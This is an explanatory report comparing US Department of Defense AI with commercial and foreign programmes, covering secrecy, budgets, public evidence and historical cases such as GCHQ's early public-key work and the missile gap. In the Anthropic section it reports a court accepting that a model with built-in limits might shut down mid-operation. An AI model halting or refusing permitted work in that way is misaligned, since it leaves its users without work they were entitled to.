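# How US Department of Defense AI compares with civilian and foreign programmes, and how well public sources can show it

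## The programmes compared and what "capability" means

The US Department of Defense (DoD) pays for research in artificial intelligence (AI), buys AI products from companies and uses AI in military operations. It keeps part of this work secret. Since September 2025 it has also used the name Department of War, a secondary title based on an executive order, but only Congress can change its legal name.

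Judgements of the department's AI differ widely. In 2021 a former Pentagon software chief told the *Financial Times* that the United States had already lost the AI contest with China. *Eye to eye in AI* (Nurkin and Konaev, 2022), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, called that view fatalist, though it agreed that time was short. Others suspect that secret programmes are years ahead of anything a company sells. Such disagreements often come from comparing different things, so it helps to distinguish the organisations before asking which is ahead.

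### The organisations

Of the many parts of DoD that work on AI, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has the widest remit. Its main job is adoption, meaning putting existing AI systems into regular use. A December 2021 memo created CDAO as the successor to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which DoD had set up in June 2018, and had the new office report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025 a later deputy secretary moved it down a level, under the department's research and engineering chief. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes this as an effective demotion. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the move signalled to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters of the move said it would bring research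 and fielding together.

The department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a reprint of the department's announcement. The change follows a presidential order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and does not mark a technical advance. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) pointed out that researchers mostly use "super intelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human intelligence. She also found that the office's website now named only its two most senior officials. Most public sources on the office use its older name, CDAO.

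CDAO oversees the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built. It is the US military's main AI-assisted system for analysing intelligence and proposing targets. CDAO also runs GenAI.mil, a web portal where DoD staff use commercial chatbots for unclassified work.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities and companies to do high-risk research and has no laboratories of its own. The Air Force, Army and Navy do have laboratories, where government scientists apply AI to such things as sensors and uncrewed vehicles. Several intelligence agencies are also part of DoD. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite and aerial images. Both have obvious uses for AI and disclose little about them. DoD's in-house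 research is the work it does itself or directly funds, as distinct from the products it buys ready-made.

The 17 national laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, not DoD. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design nuclear weapons, and several run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Much of their work has a military purpose, but crediting it to DoD in a comparison would mix two departments.

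OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and sell them to civilians and governments. Palantir instead fits other firms' models into software that analysts and commanders use. In China, companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), aim for "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout weapons, communications and command. The PLA draws on its own research institutes and universities, on state-owned arms and electronics groups such as Norinco and China Electronics Technology Group, and on private technology firms. Its interests look much like DoD's and, according to Nurkin and Konaev, include training and simulation, swarms of autonomous vehicles and information operations.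 They add that the full scope of China's activity is not widely known.

### From funder to customer

AI began with civilian funding, and military money soon followed. The Dartmouth summer workshop of 1956, where the field took its name, was supported by a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation and help from industry. The Air Force paid for nearly all of Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic and that many regard as the first successful AI program.

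The scale of funding changed in 1962, when DARPA opened an office for information processing. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the agency provided most US support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. Its early funding terms were generous. Project MAC, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme on sharing one computer among many users, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

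The Air Force paid for Logic Theorist six years before DARPA's computing office existed. DENDRAL, the chemistry program that pioneered expert systems (software that applies rules drawn from specialists), started partly on a NASA grant. *AI Next Campaign* nonetheless credits DARPA's research with "the first AI successes, such as expert systems and search".

The freedom narrowed after 1969, when the Mansfield Amendment limited DoD's basic research to projects with a direct use for specific military functions. DARPA's managers now had to justify AI research by its value to the forces. In 1971 they began a five-year speech-recognition programme at $3 million a year. Its director wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers called for 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room. HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came close to the programme's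 goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled at the start how to run the tests, so people inside DARPA disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded, and the agency ended it. Judging success is even harder for outsiders comparing secret programmes.

IBM continued to invest in speech recognition, and two researchers from the Carnegie Mellon project later founded Dragon Systems, whose 1997 dictation software developed directly from work DARPA had paid for in the early 1970s. DARPA returned to speech in 1984 under its Strategic Computing Program. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, describes the programme's plan as a pyramid, with progress in microelectronics and computer design at the bottom supporting the technologies above. This time the agency and its researchers agreed the tests beforehand and held them every year. Companies and universities from several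 countries took part, and the best methods spread quickly into commercial products.

By 2017 DoD was trying to catch up with industry. That April it launched Project Maven, the origin of today's Maven system, to pick out objects in drone video. Colin Carroll, who worked on the project from the beginning, later said it had a budget of $257 million a year, with a lot of the money going to industry, and employed 400 people to label images. The military also continued to fund research. In September 2018 DARPA announced more than $2 billion over several years for AI that could adapt to changing situations (DARPA 2018). Yet in 2023 *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), judged that DoD still lagged significantly behind commercial industry.

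DoD responded by buying AI from commercial firms. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that DoD chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to develop AI for national security tasks. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that by the end of August 2026 GenAI.mil offered xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini.

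DARPA once paid for most American AI research, but it has adjusted to this division of labour by looking for work that the companies leave undone. In 2026 it and NSF, the US National Science Foundation, announced AI Forge, a programme of university-led research on 15 problems in understanding what a model is doing, keeping it within set bounds and making it withstand deliberate attack. The two agencies argue that companies neglect such problems because they have no immediate commercial use. That is only partly right, since the leading companies have teams working on all three areas, though the problems are harder on a battlefield than in an office. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, took it as given that the companies build the large models.

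### Four questions about capability

AI developers use "capability" for what a model can do, usually on a test. In military usage it means the ability to carry out a task under given conditions, which also takes trained people, working communications and supplies. A programme can have plenty of one and little of the other. Four questions keep the matter straight:

- Who builds the best models? The measure is performance on general tasks such as writing software, reasoning or interpreting images.
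- Who does the best military research? This covers problems peculiar to war, such as recognising camouflaged vehicles or steering a drone while an enemy jams its signals.
- Who puts AI into use fastest? What counts is the delay between a system's appearance and its regular use, and how many people then use it.
- Who gains the most military effect? A force gains effect if AI helps it find targets sooner, lose fewer people or win battles it would otherwise lose.

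A capability gap is therefore always a gap on some stated measure, such as months of delay or systems in use.

Anthropic's model Claude shows how far the answers can diverge. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that DoD relied on Claude for classified work until 2026, and that Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". DoD thus had one of the best models in the world on its secret networks, but Anthropic had built it for general customers, so its presence there is no evidence about the quality of DoD's own research.

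The evidence on adoption is mixed. DoD put a leading model on classified networks quickly for a department whose software projects routinely take years. CDAO reported that GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, had a million users in 2026, who had entered nearly 40 million prompts. That averages fewer than 40 each, which is light use for a tool meant to change how people work, although the average will hide some heavy users. One official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous estimate about ordinary office work, and the official's reasons are more informative than the ratio. GenAI.mil did not connect to other software or to the official's inbox, and the official could not build agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Yet a DoD team had been teaching sailors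 in Hawaii to build agents that July, so what users could do evidently depended on where in the department they worked.

None of this shows whether the armed forces fight better. A force can adopt AI faster than any other and gain almost nothing if the AI speeds up work that wasn't holding the force back. CSIS illustrates this with a car factory that can produce 10 engines and 100 wheels a month. If an AI system triples the output of wheels, the factory still makes only 10 cars, because engines are the bottleneck. Similarly, stealthier fighters may do little for an air force whose runways and fuel tanks are under missile attack.

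### Access, ownership and national strength

DoD had access to Claude but did not own it. Fully owning a model means holding its trained parameters, needing nobody's permission to use or change it, and having the staff, data and compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) to make the next one. Access means using a model on terms someone else has a say in. An open-weight model falls between the two, since a military can run and modify its copy indefinitely but depends on others for a successor.

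The practical difference between owning a model and buying access to one became clear in 2026. Anthropic would not let DoD use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and DoD insisted on a right to all lawful uses. An owner could have removed the limits, but DoD was a customer and could only negotiate or leave. When talks failed, DoD designated the company a supply chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld that decision by two votes to one in September, a month after another judge had struck down a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that a model with too many built-in limits might shut down in the middle of an operation.

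DoD switched from Anthropic to other suppliers, and Michael said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had an interest in saying that the switch went smoothly, but its completion within months still suggests that access is less fragile than it sounds when several suppliers compete. Michael also raised the risk that any one model DoD relies on may not keep up with the frontier, which would apply equally to a model that DoD trained and owned.

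A country's strength in AI does not automatically pass to its armed forces either. CSIS describes a Ukrainian army unit that was using AI to find camouflaged targets in 2022. Two volunteer engineers had developed and fielded the system within weeks, working directly with the soldiers. The US Department of Defense struggled to do anything comparable, although the United States was a leading AI power and Ukraine was not. One success that reached the news cannot show that Ukraine was faster in general, but it does show that a small team close to its users can get ahead of a much richer institution. Similarly, strong models from Chinese companies do not prove that the PLA uses them well, nor would a slow PLA mean that the companies were weak.

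### The kinds of public evidence

Nobody outside these organisations can test their systems side by side. The public evidence is indirect, and it comes from:

- past cases in which secret research later came to light, or in which one government misjudged another's technology;
- audits, official inventories of AI systems, and budgets;
- research programmes, scientific publications and staffing;
- the chips, electricity and buildings that a large AI model requires, which are hard to hide;
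- agreements that put commercial models on military networks, including contracts that *The Intercept* sued to obtain, the subject of Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*;
- Chinese military procurement records, among them requests for proposal, the notices in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites bids;
- model test scores, indices that rank countries, and experts' estimates;
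- accounts of AI in wars and military exercises.

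## What secrecy keeps out of the public record

US law allows DoD to withhold much of what an outsider would need to compare AI programmes, and DoD's suppliers also keep secrets. Under some rules, DoD can hide a programme's existence. More often, the programme is public but how well it works is secret.

### Classification and special access

A 2009 executive order sets three levels of classification by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Officials can classify a weapon's capabilities, a system's weaknesses, or a collection of harmless facts that together reveal something new. A contract for software that finds vehicles in drone video may therefore be public while the information needed to compare military research stays secret, including the software's error rate, its training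 images and the conditions in which it fails.

People with a security clearance can see information at that level only if they need it for a particular job. Special access programmes restrict access further, typically with a list of approved people and separate rooms and computers. DoD acknowledges some of these programmes and keeps the existence of others secret. By law it reports on them to the defence committees of Congress every year, but the secretary can restrict the most sensitive details to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. Most members of Congress, and most of DoD's own AI staff, could be unaware of a secret AI programme, so an official may sincerely but wrongly deny that one exists.

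These barriers also make AI harder to build. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an intelligence analyst who works on Iraq and should not read reports from secret sources in China. A model trained on all of an agency's files could reveal those sources to anyone who asked the right question. Many agencies' suppliers avoid this through retrieval, which keeps the documents in a separate library. Software looks up only the documents the analyst may see, and a commercial model uses them to write its answer without keeping them.

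Retrieval protects the secret data, but the model learns nothing lasting from it. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at CSIS, told German this was a Catch-22, since a model given too much data holds too much information and one given too little cannot do its job. Secret data is DoD's most plausible source of an advantage over AI companies, yet the department cannot freely train models on it. In 2026, a report that DoD was discussing such training drew immediate criticism. ISOO (2026), the government office that oversees the classification system, acknowledged in March that agencies often adopt AI faster than anyone can write guidance for it.

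### Secret budgets

The United States publishes two totals for intelligence spending. The National Intelligence Program funds the intelligence agencies, including large DoD agencies such as the NSA. The Military Intelligence Program funds intelligence work that supports tactical military operations. The Director of National Intelligence must by law publish the national total within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. No statute requires DoD to publish the military total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, but the department has disclosed totals going back to 2007.

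Congress gave the national intelligence programme $73.3 billion for fiscal 2025, according to ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*. DoD announced on 30 October that the military intelligence programme had received $30.9 billion for fiscal 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program*, 2026). That was $2.7 billion less than the administration had requested.

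ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives a request of $81.9 billion, the same as the year before. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives $50.0 billion, up 49% from $33.6 billion. DoD says all other figures and details are classified, so the extra $16.4 billion could include a very large AI programme or none at all.

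The two totals also do not cover all of DoD's secret spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's statement on the 2026 defence budget refers to classified annexes, which only people with security clearance can see. DoD's public list of research spending includes lines labelled "Classified Programs", each with an amount but no description.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a secret total. In *$44 B Intelligence Budget*, Lewis (2005) recalled that in December 2004 he had used scraps of public information to estimate US intelligence spending at about $41 billion. Less than a year later, a senior intelligence official mentioned at a conference that it was $44 billion, which put Lewis's estimate within 7%. The CIA had long argued that publishing such a total could seriously damage national security. But Lewis could not have worked out from the total how much was spent on computers.

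Officials with clearances may also struggle to get secret information. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, has been reviewing the intelligence agencies' secret spending. Raw Story's *CIA stonewalls the White House* (2026), which summarises reporting by NBC News, cites two unnamed people who said the CIA had made this review difficult. One said CIA staff often came to meetings without answers to OMB's questions. The CIA called the allegations "demonstrably false".

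### Unpublished research and secret patents

DoD publishes a good deal of the research it funds. Since 1985, government policy has been to leave fundamental research (basic and applied work whose results scientists would ordinarily publish) unrestricted unless it is classified. Work closer to a weapon faces more limits, even when it is unclassified. A contract may forbid a company to release information without DoD's approval, and export-control law restricts sharing technical data with foreigners. DoD also marks many technical reports for distribution only within the government or to its contractors.

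A university team can publish a new way to recognise objects in images, but the engineers who adapt it to a missile's camera cannot publish their work. DoD's published papers therefore overrepresent its early research relative to its engineering.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must also withhold a patent application from publication, and refuse to grant the patent, if the head of an interested agency judges that disclosure would harm national security. Both restrictions last as long as the national interest requires (Federal Register, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long tracked government secrecy, has pointed out that the power extends to private inventions that the government neither owns nor controls.

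At the end of fiscal 2024 there were 6,471 secrecy orders in force, according to the patent office's figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. A speaker in the video transcript *Your patent sucks* gives a later count of 6,543. The number of new orders has grown much faster than the total:

| Fiscal year | New secrecy orders | Of which DoD orders for classified inventions | Total in force |
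|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 1 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 0 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 8 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 94 | 6,471 |

The Navy sponsored 168 of the new secrecy orders in 2024 and the Air Force 113. The Defense Technology Security Administration, a DoD agency that reviews exports of sensitive technology, sponsored 46, up from two in 2023. The jump in new orders could reflect a change in screening rather than a surge in secret invention. When the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reviewed secrecy orders, the government had not released its criteria for issuing them, so outsiders could not tell how broadly it applied those criteria.

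The published counts do not separate AI from other technologies, such as submarines or explosives. Even if they did, they would be a poor guide to AI, because a developer can keep a training method secret by not applying for a patent.

### Requests for government records

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act has nine exemptions. The important ones for military AI cover classified information, companies' trade secrets and confidential business information, drafts and advice that precede a decision, and records protected by a separate law. One such law lets DoD withhold unclassified technical data with a military use if the data is subject to export controls.

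An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records, if answering would reveal a secret. For this to work, it has to give the same reply whether or not a secret programme exists. Such a refusal is therefore not evidence of a hidden programme, though people often treat it as a hint.

Some less sensitive material does become public through records requests. The Federation of American Scientists used them to obtain counts of patent secrecy orders, and *The Intercept* obtained AI contracts after it sued.

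### The exemption from AI inventories

Civilian agencies must publish lists of how they use AI. They reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than a year earlier, according to FedScoop. That count includes planned, experimental and retired uses as well as those in operation, but it leaves out DoD and the intelligence agencies.

DoD's AI uses are omitted because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which set a reporting deadline of 22 December 2025, exempted the department by name. The exemption covers every use, however harmless, so DoD may leave out a chatbot that drafts memos as well as software that proposes targets.

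Other agencies have a narrower exemption that covers only national security uses, as Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* explains. The Department of Energy therefore has to report ordinary uses of AI at its national laboratories but can omit work on nuclear weapons. Because of these rules, a longer list from the laboratories than from DoD would not show that the laboratories use more AI.

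Ending the exemption would help less than it might seem. OMB lets agencies report standard commercial AI products collectively, because listing each use would be impractical, and much of the AI DoD buys would probably qualify. Civilian agencies have also kept poor lists. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories. Two inventories included uses the agencies later decided were not AI. For now, any count of DoD's AI uses must come from auditors or the department itself.

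### What the companies keep secret

The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to private companies, so outsiders know only what AI developers choose to publish, what regulators require them to disclose and what leaks. For example, when OpenAI agreed in 2026 to supply DoD with models for classified work, it posted excerpts from the contract, and critics argued over the wording.

In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity argued that this missed the point and that the real test would be the safeguards and monitoring. Outsiders can see even less of those than of the contract. The post also reports that OpenAI would not work with DoD's intelligence agencies for the time being, and that its leaders had promised to announce any change. A DoD official told German that the department wanted AI tools at every classification level,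 but declined to discuss the timeline or the software's design.

Companies also keep their methods secret, mainly from each other. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware, the compute and how the company assembled the training data. DoD may see more than the public does when it negotiates as a customer, but probably not all of a company's methods.

Companies also sometimes have better models than the ones they sell. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but the public first saw it in March 2023. During those seven months, anyone who compared a government model with the best commercial product would have underestimated OpenAI. A secret DoD model could outperform everything on the market and still be behind a model that a company was testing privately. Theories of a hidden military lead tend to overlook this because they assume that only the government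 keeps models secret.

### What silence is evidence of

Secrecy can hide weak programmes as well as strong ones. In October 2026 David Rush, a former senior CIA official, pleaded guilty to a fraud that cost the government about $194 million. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Federal Employee Pleads Guilty to Defrauding the Federal Government* (2026), he had invented official authorities, including a special access programme. The Washington Times (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that he pitched the programme as a way to keep the government running after a disaster such as nuclear war, and that most of his CIA colleagues could not see what it did.

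Rush's programme had an important-sounding purpose and a great deal of money, but it was fake. The same secrecy rules that would cover a real breakthrough protected it until the CIA's own investigators caught the fraud. The case involved neither DoD nor AI, and it doesn't show how common such frauds are.

Secrecy is more likely to hide ordinary failure than fraud. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to conceal inefficiency or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders cannot check whether they obey. DoD can still announce its successes, such as GenAI.mil's million users. Civilian agencies must list the AI uses they have dropped, which made up about 9% of the 2025 total, but DoD does not have to. Its public record may therefore make its programmes look better than they are.

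How much, then, should the lack of any sign of a secret lead count against one? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to work it out. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that there is a 5% chance that DoD secretly has a better model than any company. If it has no such model, suppose that there is a 99% chance of seeing no trace of one, with the other 1% allowing for false rumours and misread contracts. Let *h* be the chance that a real lead would leave no trace. Then:

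Chance of a lead, given silence = (0.05 × *h*) ÷ (0.05 × *h* + 0.95 × 0.99)

Suppose DoD has a secret lead in 500 of 10,000 imaginary cases, or 5%, and public sources show no sign of a lead in 9,405 of the other 9,500. If a real lead would stay hidden half the time, public sources also show no sign of one in 250 of the 500. A lead then exists in 250 of the 9,655 cases with no public sign, or about 2.6%, so the lack of a sign cuts the original chance almost in half. If a real lead would stay hidden nine times in ten, it exists in 450 of 9,855 such cases, or about 4.6%, so the lack of a sign barely changes the chance.

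The same calculation applies to an apparent trace, such as a leak or an odd contract. If half of real leads leave a trace, and false traces appear in 1% of cases without a lead, a trace raises the chance of a lead from 5% to about 72%. But 1% is probably too low for a subject that attracts so much rumour. At 10%, the chance rises only to about 21%.

The lack of news about secret DoD AI is better evidence against a secret frontier model than against a secret lead in military research, because a frontier model would be harder to hide. The chips and electricity it needs would give it many chances to leave a trace, though how well a government could hide a computer of that size is disputed. Adapting an existing model to secret radar data might take only a few dozen people and computers that DoD already owns.

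The public record is good evidence about wide adoption, because a tool with hundreds of thousands of users is almost impossible to keep secret. Evidence about the PLA also has to be judged case by case, especially as some Chinese documents that were once public have since disappeared. Cancelled projects are perhaps the easiest to hide, because they leave no working system for anyone to notice, so a lack of reported failures is little evidence of success.

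## Past cases of secret research leads and misjudged rivals

Governments have sometimes been years ahead of open research without outsiders knowing. The best-documented cases come from cryptography, and they are one reason to take seriously the idea that DoD has better AI than it shows. Governments have also badly misjudged their rivals, even with large intelligence agencies studying them.

### Public-key cryptography

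Until the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages, and somebody had to deliver that key. In the late 1960s British military officials expected that cheap radios would soon put every soldier in contact with an officer, and they saw no way to deliver so many keys. In 1969 they took the problem to James Ellis, a cryptographer at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency.

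*The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999) describes how Ellis came across a wartime telephone company report on keeping calls private. The person receiving the call added noise to the line so that eavesdroppers couldn't hear the speaker, and then subtracted it. The speaker needed no secret. Ellis proved that coded messages could in principle work the same way, and wrote this up in January 1970.

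To make it practical, he needed a calculation that was easy to do but hard to undo without an extra piece of information. GCHQ's mathematicians looked for one for three years. Then Clifford Cocks, a new recruit from Cambridge, heard about the problem and solved it in half an hour.

Cocks's method relies on prime numbers. Suppose the receiver picks 3 and 11, keeps them secret and publishes their product, 33. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 33rd power, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, which is 8. The receiver uses 3 and 11 to work out that 7 is the power needed to recover the 2: 8 to the 7th power, divided by 33, leaves a remainder of 2. Anyone can factor 33, but an eavesdropper cannot factor the product of primes that are hundreds of digits long.

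In 1974 Malcolm Williamson tried to find a flaw in his colleague Cocks's method and instead discovered a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially Cocks's method in 1977, and it became known as RSA after their initials. GCHQ was ahead by more than six years on the general idea, about four on RSA and about two on key agreement. It announced this only on 16 December 1997, three weeks after Ellis died.

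Diffie heard a rumour in the early 1980s and went to Cheltenham to ask Ellis about it. Academics had caught up by then, so the work had stayed secret for as long as it was ahead of public research. Even the agencies could not be sure how far ahead they were. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* quotes an NSA mathematician who wrote in 1979 of ideas "formerly … known (as we suppose) only to us".

Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Non-Secret Encryption*, argued that GCHQ had found the mathematics first but "never understood its significance". In his view, armies could deliver keys down the chain of command, so GCHQ did not see the discovery as a way to distribute them, and it did not think of digital signatures. He seems to be wrong about the keys, since Ellis had been asked to solve the problem of distributing them. But he is right that military use came late. The first military device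 to use public-key cryptography, a secure telephone, dates from the mid-1980s.

One obstacle was that the computers of the early 1970s were too slow, and another was isolation. Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers* quotes a later paper in which Williamson admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" and wanted help from someone who knew more number theory, whereas a university mathematician could have asked anyone in the world. Campbell also reports that a leading American designer of equipment for verifying arms-control treaties first learned of digital signatures from *Scientific American*. The published version allowed the United States to have RSA inside monitoring boxes around a Soviet nuclear test site by 1986.

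Historians initially had some reason to be wary of GCHQ's story, because the agency released retyped papers rather than the originals. It later put scans of two originals online, and they closely match the retyped versions. GCHQ had the world's best research on this subject, but that research was little used and had little military effect.

### A cipher with a hidden strength

A second lead lasted longer, and a private company shared it. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's team designed a cipher with technical advice from the NSA, and in 1977 the government adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The cipher's workings were public, but IBM's reasons for the design were not, and many people suspected a deliberate weakness.

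Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that the opposite was true. He had been on the design team, which by 1974 knew of a powerful attack that academics would later call differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets a machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES combines each piece of a message with part of the key through an operation called exclusive or, written ⊕. If *a* and *b* are matching pieces of the two messages and *k* is the key, then:

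(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key cancels out, so the attacker can work out the difference between the two pieces without it. DES then feeds each piece through a lookup table. If a table turns one difference into another unusually often, the attacker can follow the pattern through the cipher and eventually deduce the key.

IBM therefore chose tables in which, for any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference. Each table along the attacker's path cuts the chance of success to a quarter or less of what it was. If the tables act independently, a path through ten of them succeeds less than once in a million tries.

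IBM kept all this secret after discussions with the NSA. The attack worked on many other ciphers, and publishing it would have reduced an American advantage in code-breaking. The method appeared in the open literature only around 1990, about 16 years after IBM knew of it. Biham and Shamir, who had developed it independently, wrote in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith told them about IBM's earlier work shortly before their book went to press. Their attack on DES needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, far too many to be practical.

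Coppersmith's account has some independent support, although he had an obvious interest in defending his own design. The tables had been public since the 1970s, and other researchers had already worked out several of the design rules from them.

### The NSA's unexplained numbers

Secrecy can also make people suspect a lead that may not exist. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used for digital signatures. The NSA had supplied the "seeds", the numbers from which the curves are calculated, without saying where they came from. Some people feared that the NSA knew of a weakness in a small class of curves and had searched for seeds that produced a curve in that class. The fear had some basis, since the NSA did put a backdoor in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST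 curves*.

The usual story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds from a joke phrase such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October that the seeds came from timestamps. A program had fed the time on the computer's clock into an ordinary random number generator and tried the results in order until one gave a valid curve. Valsorda (2026) confirmed this with his own version of the program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

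The most worrying attack cryptographers had imagined would have required choosing from about 2⁷⁰ seeds. The seeds date from 1997 and 1998, and two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could pick any of those seconds and any of the first 16 valid candidates for each, it had only about a billion options (2³⁰), a trillion times too few. Valsorda included the 16 candidates to be generous, because about half the valid seeds are missing from the published standard and nobody knows why.

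Most researchers already trusted the curves. The discovery removes one of the better-known reasons for thinking that the NSA knew something special about them in the 1990s, though it does not reveal everything the agency knew. It also shows that an insider's sincere recollection can be wrong, which is also a risk when former officials describe secret programmes.

These cases don't show how often secret research gets ahead. GCHQ chose to reveal its lead, but agencies have little reason to publicise the times they learned something from a journal. Leads that are still classified are also missing from the history.

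### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said the country was mass-producing the missiles. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, and Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

The missile gap was in the United States' favour by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. American agencies had disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but all their 1960 estimates were too high. The CORONA satellite programme began to settle the matter. Its first successful flight, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

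In June 1961, the official US estimate was still 50 to 100 operational Soviet long-range missile launchers. The State Department's text of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows that by September the agencies had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, with only the Air Force objecting.

| Estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile strength | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force |
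|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 forecast for mid-1961 | about 50 | between the other two | about 200 |
| 1960 forecast for mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| September 1961 estimate of current strength | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |
| September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 | 75–125 | 75–125 | about 250 |

The new forecast was much better than the old ones. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, put the number of operational launchers at 105 to 120 in October 1963.

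Self-interest explains part of the original error. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, gave the highest figures, but the Army's and Navy's were also too high. *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, written for the president in September 1961 when Cabell was acting head of the CIA, identifies another cause. The agency had assumed that the Soviets were steadily deploying their first missile, but the Soviets had found it too cumbersome, built only a few launchers and moved on to a better design.

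The analysts correctly judged that the Soviet Union could build the missile, but wrongly inferred that it had fielded large numbers of them. The agencies' estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, however, held up when the new evidence came in. Analysts today could easily repeat the mistake with the PLA by inferring from strong Chinese AI models that it has deployed such models widely.

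Launch sites are also easier to count than AI systems. A satellite can photograph a missile complex, but a drone with good target-recognition software looks much like one without it.

### The price of Soviet weapons

The CIA made a different error about Soviet defence spending, this time estimating too low. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate for the 1970s. It also raised the share going to equipment and construction. According to *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, an article critical of the agency, the CIA's director had told Congress that this share fell from about 40% in 1960 to about 20% in 1972. The revised figure was about 40% for the years since 1970. Together, the two changes roughly quadrupled the estimated cost of equipment and construction.

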